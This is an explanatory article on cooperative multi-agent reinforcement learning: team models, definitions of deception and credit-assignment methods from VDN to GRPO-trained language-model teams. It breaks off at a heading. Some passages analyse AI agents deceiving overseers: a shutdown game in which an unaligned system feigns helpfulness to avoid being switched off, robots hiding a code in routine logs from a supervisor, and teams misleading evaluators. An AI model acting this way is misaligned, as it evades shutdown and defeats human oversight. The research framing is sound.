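# Cooperative multi-agent learning and deception

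## What do cooperation and deception mean for learning agents?

Cooperative multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning that trains several programs, called agents, to act as a team, usually by giving them all the same reward. Typical applications are fleets of warehouse robots, search-and-rescue teams and teammates in video games. Teammates rarely observe the same things, so they rely on each other's signals, which can be misleading. Whether an agent ever gains by sending a misleading signal depends mostly on how its reward relates to the other agents' rewards. Determining this requires a precise model of a team and a definition of deception that applies to software.

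### From one learner to a team

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far. One complete run is an episode, and the return is the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent starts out acting more or less at random, and the learning algorithm shifts its policy towards behaviour that brought higher returns. Nothing in this procedure favours honesty, so if a misleading signal raises the return, training reinforces it like any other behaviour that does so.

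Splitting a task among several learners gives each one fewer actions to choose from. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), the standard textbook, gives the example of three robots that collect items on a grid, each with six possible actions. A single controller for all three must choose among 6³ = 216 combinations at every step. Three separate agents choose among six actions each, but they have to coordinate. Separate agents are often the only option, because cars in traffic or robots out of radio contact cannot wait for a central computer.

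The usual model of a team in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) writes it as the tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩. Suppose two robots search a building with three rooms in a row for an injured person, and it takes both robots to lift the person.

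| Element | Meaning | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | robots A and B |
| S | the possible states, with probabilities for the starting state | which room holds A, which holds B and which holds the person: 27 combinations. Both robots start in the middle, and the person is equally likely to be in any room |
| {Aᵢ} | each agent's actions | go left, go right, lift |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and everyone's actions | a robot that tries to change rooms succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise stays put |
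| R | one reward for the whole team | +20 when both robots lift in the person's room at the same step, −1 for any other step |
| {Oᵢ} | what each agent can observe | "voice" or "silence" |
| O | the probability of the observations, given the actions and the new state | a robot in the person's room hears the voice 19 times in 20. Elsewhere it hears silence |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | the batteries last ten steps |
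| γ | the discount factor | 0.9 |

A rescue on the third step is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 20 = 14.3 to the team, and one on the fourth step 11.87, so the discount adds to the pressure to hurry. (Amato includes both a horizon and a discount factor, though most problems use only one.)

The task is cooperative only because both robots receive the same reward, which is why R has no index. Observations do have an index because each robot receives its own. Robot B may hear the voice on the right while A hears nothing on the left, and A's policy can use only A's own history of actions and observations. The policy needs that history because a robot that reacted only to its latest observation could not keep track of which rooms it had already tried.

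The split in information makes the problem far harder than its size suggests. Over three steps, a robot can face seven different observation histories (one before it has heard anything, two after its first observation and four after its second). With three actions for each, it has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible deterministic policies, and the pair has about 4.8 million. Over four steps the pair has roughly 206 trillion, and over all ten steps the count has 977 digits. There are better methods than listing every policy, but in the worst case solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is still "essentially doubly exponential", as Amato puts it, whereas the time to solve a fully observed problem with one decision-maker grows polynomially with its size.

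An obvious remedy is to let the robots talk. Albrecht and colleagues model this by splitting each action into a part that affects the world and a message that leaves the state unchanged but becomes part of what the other agents observe. If messages also have no direct effect on payoffs, bind no one and cannot be checked, economists call them cheap talk. The agents don't know what any message means at first. Messages acquire meaning during training, as senders and receivers adjust to one another. A learned message can therefore mislead receivers only through the way they have learned to interpret it.

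### When the rewards come apart

A partially observable stochastic game differs from a Dec-POMDP in giving each agent its own reward function Rᵢ instead of a single shared R. A Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all the Rᵢ are equal. If every agent sees the full state and all past actions, the model is a stochastic game.

The type of game depends on how the agents' reward functions relate to one another. In a common-payoff game, every agent receives the same reward, as in the search above. In a team-against-team game, the members of each side share a reward, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The search would become this kind of game if a rival company sent a second pair of robots and only the pair that reached the person first was rewarded. Mixed-motive games cover the wide range between these two types. The textbook's software for the item-collecting robots is an example, because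 only the robots that take part in collecting an item are rewarded for it. Each robot has a reason to reach an item first, but it needs help from other robots to collect some of them.

In a common-payoff game, a solution is the set of policies with the highest expected return. When agents' rewards differ, "best" has no single meaning, so researchers use equilibrium instead. A set of policies π is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. That is, Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where Uᵢ is agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ is everyone else's policies.

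An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be a bad outcome for every agent. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Albrecht and colleagues use, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −5. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Sharing rewards does not fully solve this problem. In a game where both agents get 10 if they pick the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise, it is an equilibrium for both to always pick the first action. It is also an equilibrium for each to toss a coin, which gives them an average of 5, because neither can raise that average by changing only its own strategy. A team can therefore do badly even when its members have no conflict of interest and do not mislead each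 other, so a poor team result is no evidence of deception.

### Two definitions of deception

Philosophers have long debated how to define deception. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Edwin Mahon's survey of the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional view that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. On this view, a lie that no one believes is not deception. People can also deceive without words, for example by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried or by packing a bag to make a thief think the house will be empty.

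Applied to a trained policy, "on purpose" and "believing" are the awkward parts. One response is to drop purpose and look at effects. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a large survey of the field, borrow from biologists' work on animal signals. Under their functional definition a signal is deceptive when three conditions hold:

1. The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
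2. That action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
3. The receiver's belief is out of line with the sender's own.

The gain is easy to identify for an agent trained on rewards, because it is a higher return. Language models have no running score while they work, so *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), which uses a similar definition, treats the instructions in the prompt as the goal that a deceptive output must serve.

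The other response keeps belief and intention but defines both through behaviour. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines an agent as believing a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so it would have acted differently had the effect already been guaranteed. A sender S deceives a target T about a proposition when S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the proposition although it is false, and S does not believe it.

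Their main example is a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S can defend or retreat, and T then decides whether to attack. S gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one. In one equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S earns 2 by defending but would earn only 1 by retreating, because T would attack. All three conditions hold when S is weak. T acts as though S were strong, and would have attacked had it known that S was weak. S defends in order to avoid an attack, because if T never attacked, a weak S would retreat and earn 3. And S defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not show a belief that it is strong.

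The labels "functional" and "intention-based" make these two definitions sound further apart than they are. Ward and colleagues call their intention-based definition functional too, because it needs no access to an agent's inner workings. The survey's definition leaves out intention, but its third condition still mentions the sender's belief, so it also requires an account of what a program believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) offers a pragmatic account that suits both definitions, in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts what it does. The main difference between the definitions is whether the false belief must be the sender's reason for acting or only has to benefit the sender.

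### Four test cases

Neither definition counts an honest error as deception. In one such case, robot A is in the right-hand room with the injured person, but its microphone misses the voice. A reports the room empty, and B goes elsewhere. A's behaviour is consistent with its report, and the error hurts the team, so neither definition is met. Ward and colleagues give a similar example of a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99 times in 100 and makes an honest mistake on the other.

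Their second example is a harder case for the survey's definition. A submarine truthfully signals the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the other submarine ends up with a false belief. Ward and colleagues don't count this as deception, because the sender did not intend to cause that belief. But if the sender happens to benefit from the mistake, the case meets all three of the survey's conditions, taken literally. Chen and colleagues recognize this problem and add tests to separate strategy from luck: the signal should become more likely as it benefits the sender more, it should recur in similar situations, and an experiment that intervenes on it should show that it changes what the receiver does. Under these tests the lucky submarine does not count as deceptive, but the definition comes close to requiring intention again.

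When the weak army bluffs by defending, it is deceiving under both definitions, which is the answer most people would want. But T knows that S defends regardless of strength, and it correctly puts the chance of facing a strong opponent at 0.9. T counts as holding a false belief only because Ward and colleagues equate belief with acting as though something were certain. They concede that a continuous measure of belief might be more precise. Similarly, a good poker player knows roughly how often the other side bluffs and still folds to some of the bluffs. A target can therefore be deceived in this sense while understanding the deceiver's policy perfectly and lacking only the relevant fact about the current case, such as S's strength or the other player's hand.

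**A true but misleading statement.** Suppose the reward for each item now goes to the robot that reaches it first. A searches the left-hand room twice and detects the item only on the second search. It reports just the first search to B. The report is accurate, but B concludes that the room is empty, and A collects the reward. Philosophers call this a palter, and Mahon's entry gives Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship" as an example, if Clinton meant listeners to conclude that there had never been one. Both definitions count the robot's report as deception, since neither requires the signal to be false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adopts the definition of Ward and colleagues, says explicitly that true statements and strategic omissions qualify. Anyone monitoring a team would therefore miss this deception if they only checked whether each message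 was true.

**A code that only teammates can read.** During training, two robots agree on signals that a rival pair can hear but not interpret. The rivals know they are missing something, but they are not led to believe anything false, so on a natural reading neither definition applies. Mahon reports that some philosophers count preventing someone from gaining a true belief as "negative deception", though he also gives the objection that this merely keeps the person in the dark. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, is also broader. Its test is whether an agent has an incentive to keep its target from behaving as the target would if it had the true information, and an unreadable code could easily meet that test. The narrower reading seems better for judging agents, because the broad one would count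 every encrypted channel as deception.

The code can count as deception if it looks like something else, because an outsider may then hold a false belief about the channel. Suppose the robots hide their signals in what looks like a routine status log, and a human supervisor takes the log at face value. The supervisor then falsely believes that the log contains only status reports. This meets the survey's conditions for deception if the robots gain from that belief, and it meets those of Ward and colleagues if the robots disguised the code in order to produce the belief.

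*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) raises a general objection to judging deception by outcomes. It describes a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit to it. A quarter of the time the program trades and keeps quiet, which looks exactly like deceit, but it doesn't select silence because silence is advantageous. Shkolnikov therefore proposes comparing two falsehoods, denying a trade that took place and confessing to one that did not. Only the denial protects a gain, so if a system is more prone to false denials than to false confessions, that is evidence that the advantage is causing the denials.

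The same test is fairly easy to run with trained agents. Researchers can change the reward so that the sender no longer gains from the receiver's false belief, retrain the agents, and see whether the signal survives. If it does, it was probably noise or habit. Shkolnikov adds that even a result that points to deception would not show that the system came up with the deceptive aim by itself, since its training or instructions may have supplied it. That is correct, and it matters for questions of blame, but much less for predicting when misleading signals will appear.

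Under a workable definition for learning agents, an agent deceives when it sends a signal or acts so that another agent forms a false belief whose effects benefit the deceiver's objective. The words "so that" exclude random behavior and accidents that happen to benefit the agent. Requiring a benefit ties deception to something an experimenter can measure and change.

### Teammates, opponents and overseers

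Neither definition restricts who the target may be, but the incentives differ a great deal depending on whether the target is a teammate, an opponent or an overseer. An overseer is a person or program that watches the agents, scores them or can switch them off.

An agent has the least to gain from deceiving a teammate that has the same reward. If B walks to the wrong room because of what A told it, A's return falls by exactly as much as B's. Misleading a teammate can become useful when their rewards differ, as with the robot that paltered about its second search. In a team-against-team game, each team benefits from the other's mistakes, so concealment and bluffing are ordinary good play. Chen and colleagues cite AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which used feints to draw attention away from its real attacks.

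Unlike the other parties, the overseer usually neither shares the agents' reward nor competes for it, but it can still greatly affect their return. The 2022 paper by Ward and colleagues analyses a shutdown game with one AI system and one human. The system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with the human's wishes, and only the system knows which. It chooses whether to help, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. The system gets 10 for staying on and −10 for being shut down, plus 1 if its behaviour suits its type or minus 1 if it doesn't. The human gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or sparing an aligned one, and −1 for a mistake.

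An unaligned system prefers not to help, but if it refuses, the human shuts it down and its payoff is −9. If it helps, it stays on and its payoff is +9. So in equilibrium, aligned and unaligned systems both help, the human never shuts either down, and the human's expected payoff drops from 1 to 0. Helping is cooperative, but here it also misleads the human about whether the system is aligned.

The same calculation applies if the system is replaced by a team of agents with one shared reward. The agents would have no reason to mislead one another, but if they were unaligned, they would share a reason to mislead the human. The overseer could also be an automated evaluation system, which Chen and colleagues count as a possible receiver. If that system's score is the reward, a false impression directly affects the return.

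A single message can also reach several of these targets at once. Mahon describes someone who says something false on the telephone to deceive FBI agents who are listening in. A team on an open channel can similarly mislead its opponents by using a phrase that only its members have learned to interpret correctly. In hidden-role games, an agent also does not know whether it is talking to a teammate or an opponent.

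## How are agents trained to act as a team?

Training a team first requires deciding whose reward the training should increase. *Cooperative and Competitive Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2022 survey by Jianrui Wang, Hong and colleagues, organises the field around that choice. It begins with cooperative optimisation, in which agents that each hold only part of the data look for a solution that suits them all. In distributed optimisation, the agents pass intermediate results to one another. Power stations can use this method to settle how much each should generate at the lowest total cost. In federated optimisation, many devices improve a shared model by sending updates to it instead of their raw data.

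The survey emphasizes privacy, and one common protection is to add random noise to whatever an agent sends. This makes the numbers deliberately inaccurate, but they are not deceptive under either definition in the previous section as long as the other agents know about the noise and allow for it.

The survey then distinguishes cooperative games, in which the agents minimise a global cost, from non-cooperative games, in which each agent minimises its own. A cost is a reward with its sign flipped, so common-payoff games are cooperative. Games are also dynamic if players can base their decisions on information about the other players, and static otherwise. The Prisoner's Dilemma is static, while the war game from the previous section is dynamic because T sees whether S defends before deciding whether to attack.

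These distinctions show that deception among players can benefit the deceiver mainly in dynamic games with individual costs. A deceiver needs a target that reacts to what it has signalled or done, which cannot happen in a static game played once. It also needs to gain from the target's mistake, which is unlikely when both minimise the same cost. However, the distinctions do not cover whether the information that reaches a player is true, or how the players treat anyone outside the game. A team with a single global cost counts as fully cooperative even when misleading a human supervisor is the best way to minimise that cost. The distinction between shared and individual costs also describes only the players' goals, and a team whose members share a goal perfectly may still fail to learn how to reach it.

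### Learning separately or as one

The simplest approach is to give every agent its own learning algorithm and train each one on the team reward. In independent Q-learning, agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(h, a) of the return from taking action a after history h. After each step, it moves this estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Qᵢ(h′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of its best next action. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks a random one to explore.

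Training is difficult because each agent's environment includes other agents that are also learning. Suppose both search robots are in the room with the injured person. Early in training, B chooses among its three actions at random, so A's attempt to lift succeeds one time in three and earns 6 on average (a third of 20, minus two thirds of 1). Once B has learned to lift whenever it hears the voice, the same attempt in the same situation earns about 19. *Deep multiagent reinforcement learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) calls this the moving-target problem.

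The guarantee that single-agent Q-learning will converge depends on a fixed environment. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that independent Q-learning has no such guarantee, even with unlimited exploration, though it often does surprisingly well in practice.

Independent learners also receive rewards that their own actions didn't cause. When a teammate out of sight does something useful, the team reward goes up, and the agent's algorithm credits whatever the agent was doing at the time. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls these spurious rewards.

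A single central learner that controls everyone avoids both problems, but it has to choose among every combination of the agents' actions. Sunehag and colleagues found that it also failed on fairly simple two-player tasks, because one agent did the work and the other became "lazy". Once one agent has a useful policy, the second agent's random attempts mostly hinder it and lower the team reward, so the second learns to do nothing. They give the example of a two-player football team in which the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

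Most methods since about 2017 take a middle course called centralised training with decentralised execution. Training happens in a simulator or laboratory, where the algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations and actions. This extra information helps the algorithm judge actions during training, but each finished policy must choose actions using only its own agent's history.

Agents trained together can become too used to one another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Multi-Agent Cooperation via Considering Actions of Teammates* that methods that train agents together usually fail when the size or make-up of the team changes after training.

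### Splitting one value among several agents

Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN) treat the team's value as a sum of one term per agent:

Q_tot(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

A training step goes as follows:

1. Each agent's network takes in that agent's own history and outputs a number for each of its possible actions.
2. The trainer adds up the numbers for the actions that the agents actually took, which gives Q_tot.
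3. It computes a target, y = r + γ max Q_tot(h′, a′), from the team reward and an older copy of the networks.
4. It adjusts all the networks at once to reduce the squared error (y − Q_tot)².

After training, the agents no longer need the sum. It is largest when each of its terms is largest, so each agent can pick its own highest-valued action. The general requirement is that the agents' separate best choices together form the best joint action. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) named this requirement Individual-Global-Max.

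Nobody tells VDN how much each agent contributed. If two agents' terms are 3 and 4 and the target is 10, the error of 3 pushes both terms up equally, whoever deserved it. The contributions separate only over many samples in which the agents try different combinations. Jianhao Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out where this process ends up. If the agents choose independently, try every action and can infer the state from what they observe, the best additive fit for n agents in a given state is

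Qᵢ(aᵢ) = (average of y when agent i plays aᵢ) − ((n − 1)/n) × (average of y overall)

plus a constant that doesn't affect the agent's choice. Each action therefore gets credit for how well the team did when the agent took it, averaged over whatever its teammates were doing.

A sum of one value per agent cannot represent every team payoff. For example, in a game where two agents each choose between two actions, the payoff might be 0 if both choose the first, 8 if both choose the second and 1 if they differ. In any additive table, the two matching outcomes must add up to the same total as the two mixed ones, but here the totals are 8 and 2. Under uniform sampling, the best additive fit gives the top outcome a value of 6.5 instead of 8.

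The agents still choose correctly within that game, but the error can lead them to choose wrongly in an earlier step. *QMIX* (2018), the first paper on the next method, adds a step where one agent chooses between this game and a second game that always pays 7. VDN values this game at 6.5, so the agent chooses the second.

QMIX finds the 8. It replaces the sum with a mixing function f that can take many more shapes, subject to one condition:

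Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Raising any agent's value must never lower the total. This constraint is enough to make the agents' separate choices match the best joint action. The mixer is a small neural network with non-negative weights, which a second network computes from the full state s, so the influence of A's value can vary greatly between states. The training target and squared error are the same as VDN's. Because each agent can find its best action separately, the computation needed to find the best joint action grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of agents. The trainer discards the mixer, along with its access to the full state, after training.

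Rashid and colleagues created the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge to compare such methods. It is a set of small battles in StarCraft II in which each unit has its own policy and a limited view. QMIX beat independent Q-learning and VDN in these battles, with the largest gains on the harder maps and in teams with different kinds of units.

### A game that both methods get wrong

Son and colleagues tested the methods on a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions and receive a shared payoff. One of the actions, X, could be lifting a heavy crate, which works if both agents lift and ends badly if only one does.

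| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y | Agent 2 plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays X | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays Y | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays Z | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is (X, X). But suppose the agents explore by choosing actions uniformly at random. When agent 1 plays X, its average payoff is (8 − 12 − 12)/3, or about −5.33. When it plays Y or Z, the average is (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4 for each. X therefore looks like the worst option to agent 1, and to agent 2 as well, because the game is symmetric.

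Jianhao Wang and colleagues' formula gives the exact additive fit. The overall average payoff is −40/9, half of which is −20/9, so X gets −16/3 + 20/9 ≈ −3.11, while Y and Z get −4 + 20/9 ≈ −1.78. The second column of numbers below is the sum of the two agents' terms. The last column shows what QMIX learned in Son and colleagues' experiment after 20,000 steps of purely random exploration.

| Joint action | True payoff | Best additive fit | QMIX after training |
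|---|---|---|---|
| Both play X | 8 | −6.22 | −8.08 |
| Only one plays X | −12 | −4.89 | −8.08 |
| Neither plays X | 0 | −3.56 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Both methods rank the best joint action last or tied for last, so the agents avoid X and receive a reward of 0. The VDN networks that Son and colleagues trained made the same choice. Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. An action that is excellent when the partner chooses the right action looks bad because its value is averaged over the partner's wrong actions too.

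If agent 2 plays X with probability p, then X earns agent 1 an average of 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12, while Y earns −12p. X is better whenever p is above 3/8, and uniform exploration puts p just below that, at 1/3. Agents that already play X most of the time will therefore keep doing so, and agents that mostly play Y will keep playing Y. Jianhao Wang and colleagues proved a general version of the first result. If the training data comes from the agents' current policies with little enough random exploration, additive learning has at least one stable solution that produces the optimal policy, though the agents aren't guaranteed to start near it.

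Son and colleagues blame QMIX's failure on its monotonicity condition, which seems only partly right. The figure of about −8 is the average of the five payoffs in which someone plays X. A fit with −8 in those five cells and 0 in the rest has a total squared error of 320. Another monotonic fit, with 8 for (X, X) and −6 everywhere else, has an error of only 288 and leads both agents to choose X. QMIX could therefore have represented the right answer with a smaller error, but training did not find that fit, probably because X looks bad on average from the start. VDN has no such alternative, since its best fit under uniform sampling is unique.

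The same thing happens in larger tasks. Son and colleagues also trained predators in a task where the team earned 1 point if at least two of them caught a prey together and lost points if one caught it alone. With four predators and the heavier penalties, VDN and QMIX teams learned to run away from the prey, although every agent had the same reward and none misled another.

QTRAN, Son and colleagues' own method, does find the joint action with the reward of 8. It learns both an unrestricted value and an additive value for joint actions. The two must be equal at the joint action the agents choose, and the additive value must be at least as high as the unrestricted one everywhere else. This makes training much harder, and Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN did poorly on the StarCraft battles. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) keeps the monotonic mixer and gives better joint actions more weight in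 the training error.

### Judging actions with a centralised critic

Another family of methods trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how good the actor's choices are. Because the critic is needed only during training, it can use information that the actor will never have.

The best-known early example is MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). Each agent i has a policy μᵢ that turns its observation oᵢ into an action, and a critic Qᵢ that takes in everyone's actions plus the shared training information x. The algorithm repeats these steps:

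1. Every agent acts on its own observation, with some random noise for exploration. The trainer stores what happened: the situation, all the actions, the rewards and the new situation x′.
2. For each agent i, the trainer draws a random batch of stored steps and computes the target yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′). Slow-moving copies of all the policies supply the next actions, and Qᵢ′ is a slow-moving copy of the critic.
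3. It adjusts the critic to reduce the average of (yᵢ − Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ))².
4. It adjusts the policy μᵢ in whatever direction makes agent i's own action score higher with that critic, leaving the other agents' actions as they were.
5. It moves the slow copies a small step towards the current networks.

This removes much of the moving-target problem. An independent learner's estimate of the value of lifting the injured person drifts as B's habits change, whereas MADDPG's critic keeps one estimate for lifting when B lifts and another for lifting when B walks away. The reward rᵢ is indexed by agent, so agents can have different rewards, and the same paper includes agents trained to mislead an opponent.

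MADDPG doesn't try to work out who earned a shared reward. That problem, credit assignment, is the target of COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. It builds on an older idea called the difference reward:

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a default)

In other words, agent i gets the difference between what the team earned and what it would have earned if i had done something standard instead. Computing this normally takes extra simulations, and someone has to choose the default action. COMA asks its critic instead, and uses the agent's own average behaviour as the default:

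Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by aᵢ′)

The sum runs over all of agent i's possible actions, each weighted by how likely the agent's policy is to choose it. Training makes an action more likely when this "advantage" Aᵢ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

In the crate game, COMA assigns credit correctly for each joint action but on average still steers both agents away from the best one, in which both pick X. Suppose both agents still choose at random. If both happen to pick X, the critic's value is 8, and agent 1's baseline, with agent 2 fixed at X, is −5.33. Agent 1 therefore gets an advantage of 13.33, a strong push towards X. But if agent 2 picks Y or Z, agent 1's X is worth −12 against a baseline of −4, for an advantage of −8. Averaged over agent 2's three equally likely choices, the push on X is (13.33 − 8 − 8)/3 = −0.89, while the push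 on Y is +0.44.

The swing between 13.33 and −8 comes entirely from agent 2's exploration. COMA's baseline cannot remove this kind of noise, and *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this weakness in detail. In Foerster and colleagues' own StarCraft tests, COMA outperformed other multi-agent actor-critic methods, and its best agents performed nearly as well as central controllers that had the full state. Rashid and colleagues later found that QMIX outperformed COMA.

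MAPPO (2021) is simpler than either. It applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard single-agent method, to every member of the team and gives them a shared critic that can use the full state. The critic predicts the return from the current situation, and the advantage A measures how much better or worse the result was than predicted. The update maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. If ε is 0.2, an agent gains nothing from making a successful action more than 1.2 times as likely in one update. Small steps are especially useful in a team because they also slow the changes that teammates must adapt to. Basic MAPPO has no counterfactual baseline, so teammates share the credit or blame for each result, and only repeated experience separates their contributions.

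### How a bonus can create a private goal

Designers often try to solve credit assignment by hand, giving an extra reward to the agent that seems to have helped. This speeds up learning, but it can change what the agent learns to do. Foerster and colleagues warn that individual rewards "often fail to encourage individual agents to sacrifice for the greater good".

Suppose two robot footballers, A and B, each get a reward of 1 when their team scores. A has the ball and a 50% chance of scoring. B is closely marked and would score only 30% of the time, but A cannot see this and relies on B's signal. With the shared reward alone, B expects 0.5 if A shoots and 0.3 if A passes, so B has no reason to call for the ball. If the designer adds a bonus of 1 for the scorer, B still expects 0.5 if A shoots but 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 if A passes. B therefore does better by falsely signalling that it is unmarked,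 and if A passes, the team's chance of scoring falls from 50% to 30%. Any bonus above 2/3 gives B this incentive.

Under a difference reward, B would instead lose by sending the false signal, because it changes the team's expected result by 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 compared with keeping quiet. Foerster and colleagues point out that anything an agent does to raise its difference reward also raises the team's reward, because the subtracted part does not depend on that agent's action. Sunehag and colleagues note that only a small class of extra rewards is certain to leave the best policy unchanged, even for a single agent. One such kind rewards progress and subtracts the same amount when the agent undoes it. The football bonus doesn't belong to that class, and it turns a common-payoff game into a mixed-motive one, perhaps without the designer noticing.

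### Methods and benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The methods above are several years old, but most are still standard baselines. Their results depend heavily on the benchmark. On *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, MAPPO and independent PPO both did well in most scenarios. Independent PPO, in which each agent's critic uses only that agent's observations, did better in three of them. A centralised critic therefore does not always help, and the paper suggests that it can generalise poorly or give misleading estimates. QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several scenarios. *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) compared QMIX, MADDPG and MAPPO in theory but used independent PPO in its system.

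The ranking of algorithms can change a lot when agents' rewards only partly agree. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) runs 18 algorithms on 20 mixed-motive environments. In one group of environments, COMA came second with a return of about 804,000, while MAPPO got 89,000, random play got 57,000, and independent PPO did worse than random. A fixed tit-for-tat rule finished slightly ahead of QMIX, which is designed for a single team reward. Success on a cooperative benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a method will behave when teammates' interests diverge.

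Return alone can also hide how a team is working. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compares nine methods, including VDN, QMIX and MAPPO, on how often agents get in each other's way, how often they have to stand idle and how many tasks they finish. When the team on a small task grew from three agents to five, MAPPO's throughput rose, but its return fell and conflicts became more frequent. Newer benchmarks such as *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) add opposing sides and agents with different abilities.

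### Training teams of language models

The newest work trains teams of language models, whose actions are pieces of text. Most of it adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward rᵢ becomes an advantage through comparison with the others. *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the formula:

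Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

PPO's clipped update then makes the text of the better attempts more likely. A further penalty keeps the model close to a reference version of itself.

*DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large decentralised teams, applies this to complete team runs. Training starts with a model that has already learned from examples. In each of 20 rounds, the latest version of the model controls every agent in eight separate runs of a task, and each agent makes its own local decisions. The trainer compares the results of the eight runs and updates the model on the decisions made in them. This is also centralised training with decentralised execution, but the trainer compares whole runs instead of estimating the value of joint actions.

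It also brings back the credit assignment problem in a crude form. If two of the eight runs succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When every message in a run is given that run's advantage, a message that solved the problem and one that nearly ruined the run are reinforced equally. These errors would average out over more runs, but runs with many agents and many turns take a lot of compute.

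Several methods try to make the comparison finer. Some compare attempts from the same recurring situation instead of from the start of the task. According to *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), this can still misjudge actions when two situations look alike but one agent has already done more of the groundwork. A late action then looks better than an equally useful early one because success was already closer. *SRPO* (2026) addresses which agents' outputs should share an update when they jointly cause the next change, a question specific to teams. It also describes related methods that group attempts by the agent's role, or normalise rewards separately for each agent so that very different models can train together.

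MARFT and MAPoRL stay closer to earlier methods. MARFT treats collaboration as a sequence of decisions suited to PPO, and MAPoRL uses rewards designed for teamwork. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reviews both, argues that such work has rarely addressed how fragile GRPO becomes when it is used to train a team. Assigning credit more finely would make training more efficient but would not by itself make messages more truthful, because in all of these schemes a false message that reliably raises the final score earns credit just as a true one does.

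## How do teammates learn to communicate and to model one another?

Agents find it hard to give their messages a meaning when the team's return is the only training signal. Suppose robot A knows whether an injured person is upstairs or downstairs, and robot B has to choose a floor. The team gets +1 if B chooses correctly and −1 if not. At first A sends random messages and B ignores them. B is right half the time whatever A sends, so the average reward is 0 for every message and A has no reason to prefer one. B also has no reason to start listening, because the messages are random. An informative message increases the team's reward only if the listener already interprets it correctly, and random exploration rarely produces informative messages and correct interpretations at the same time.

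### Letting the listener's error correct the speaker

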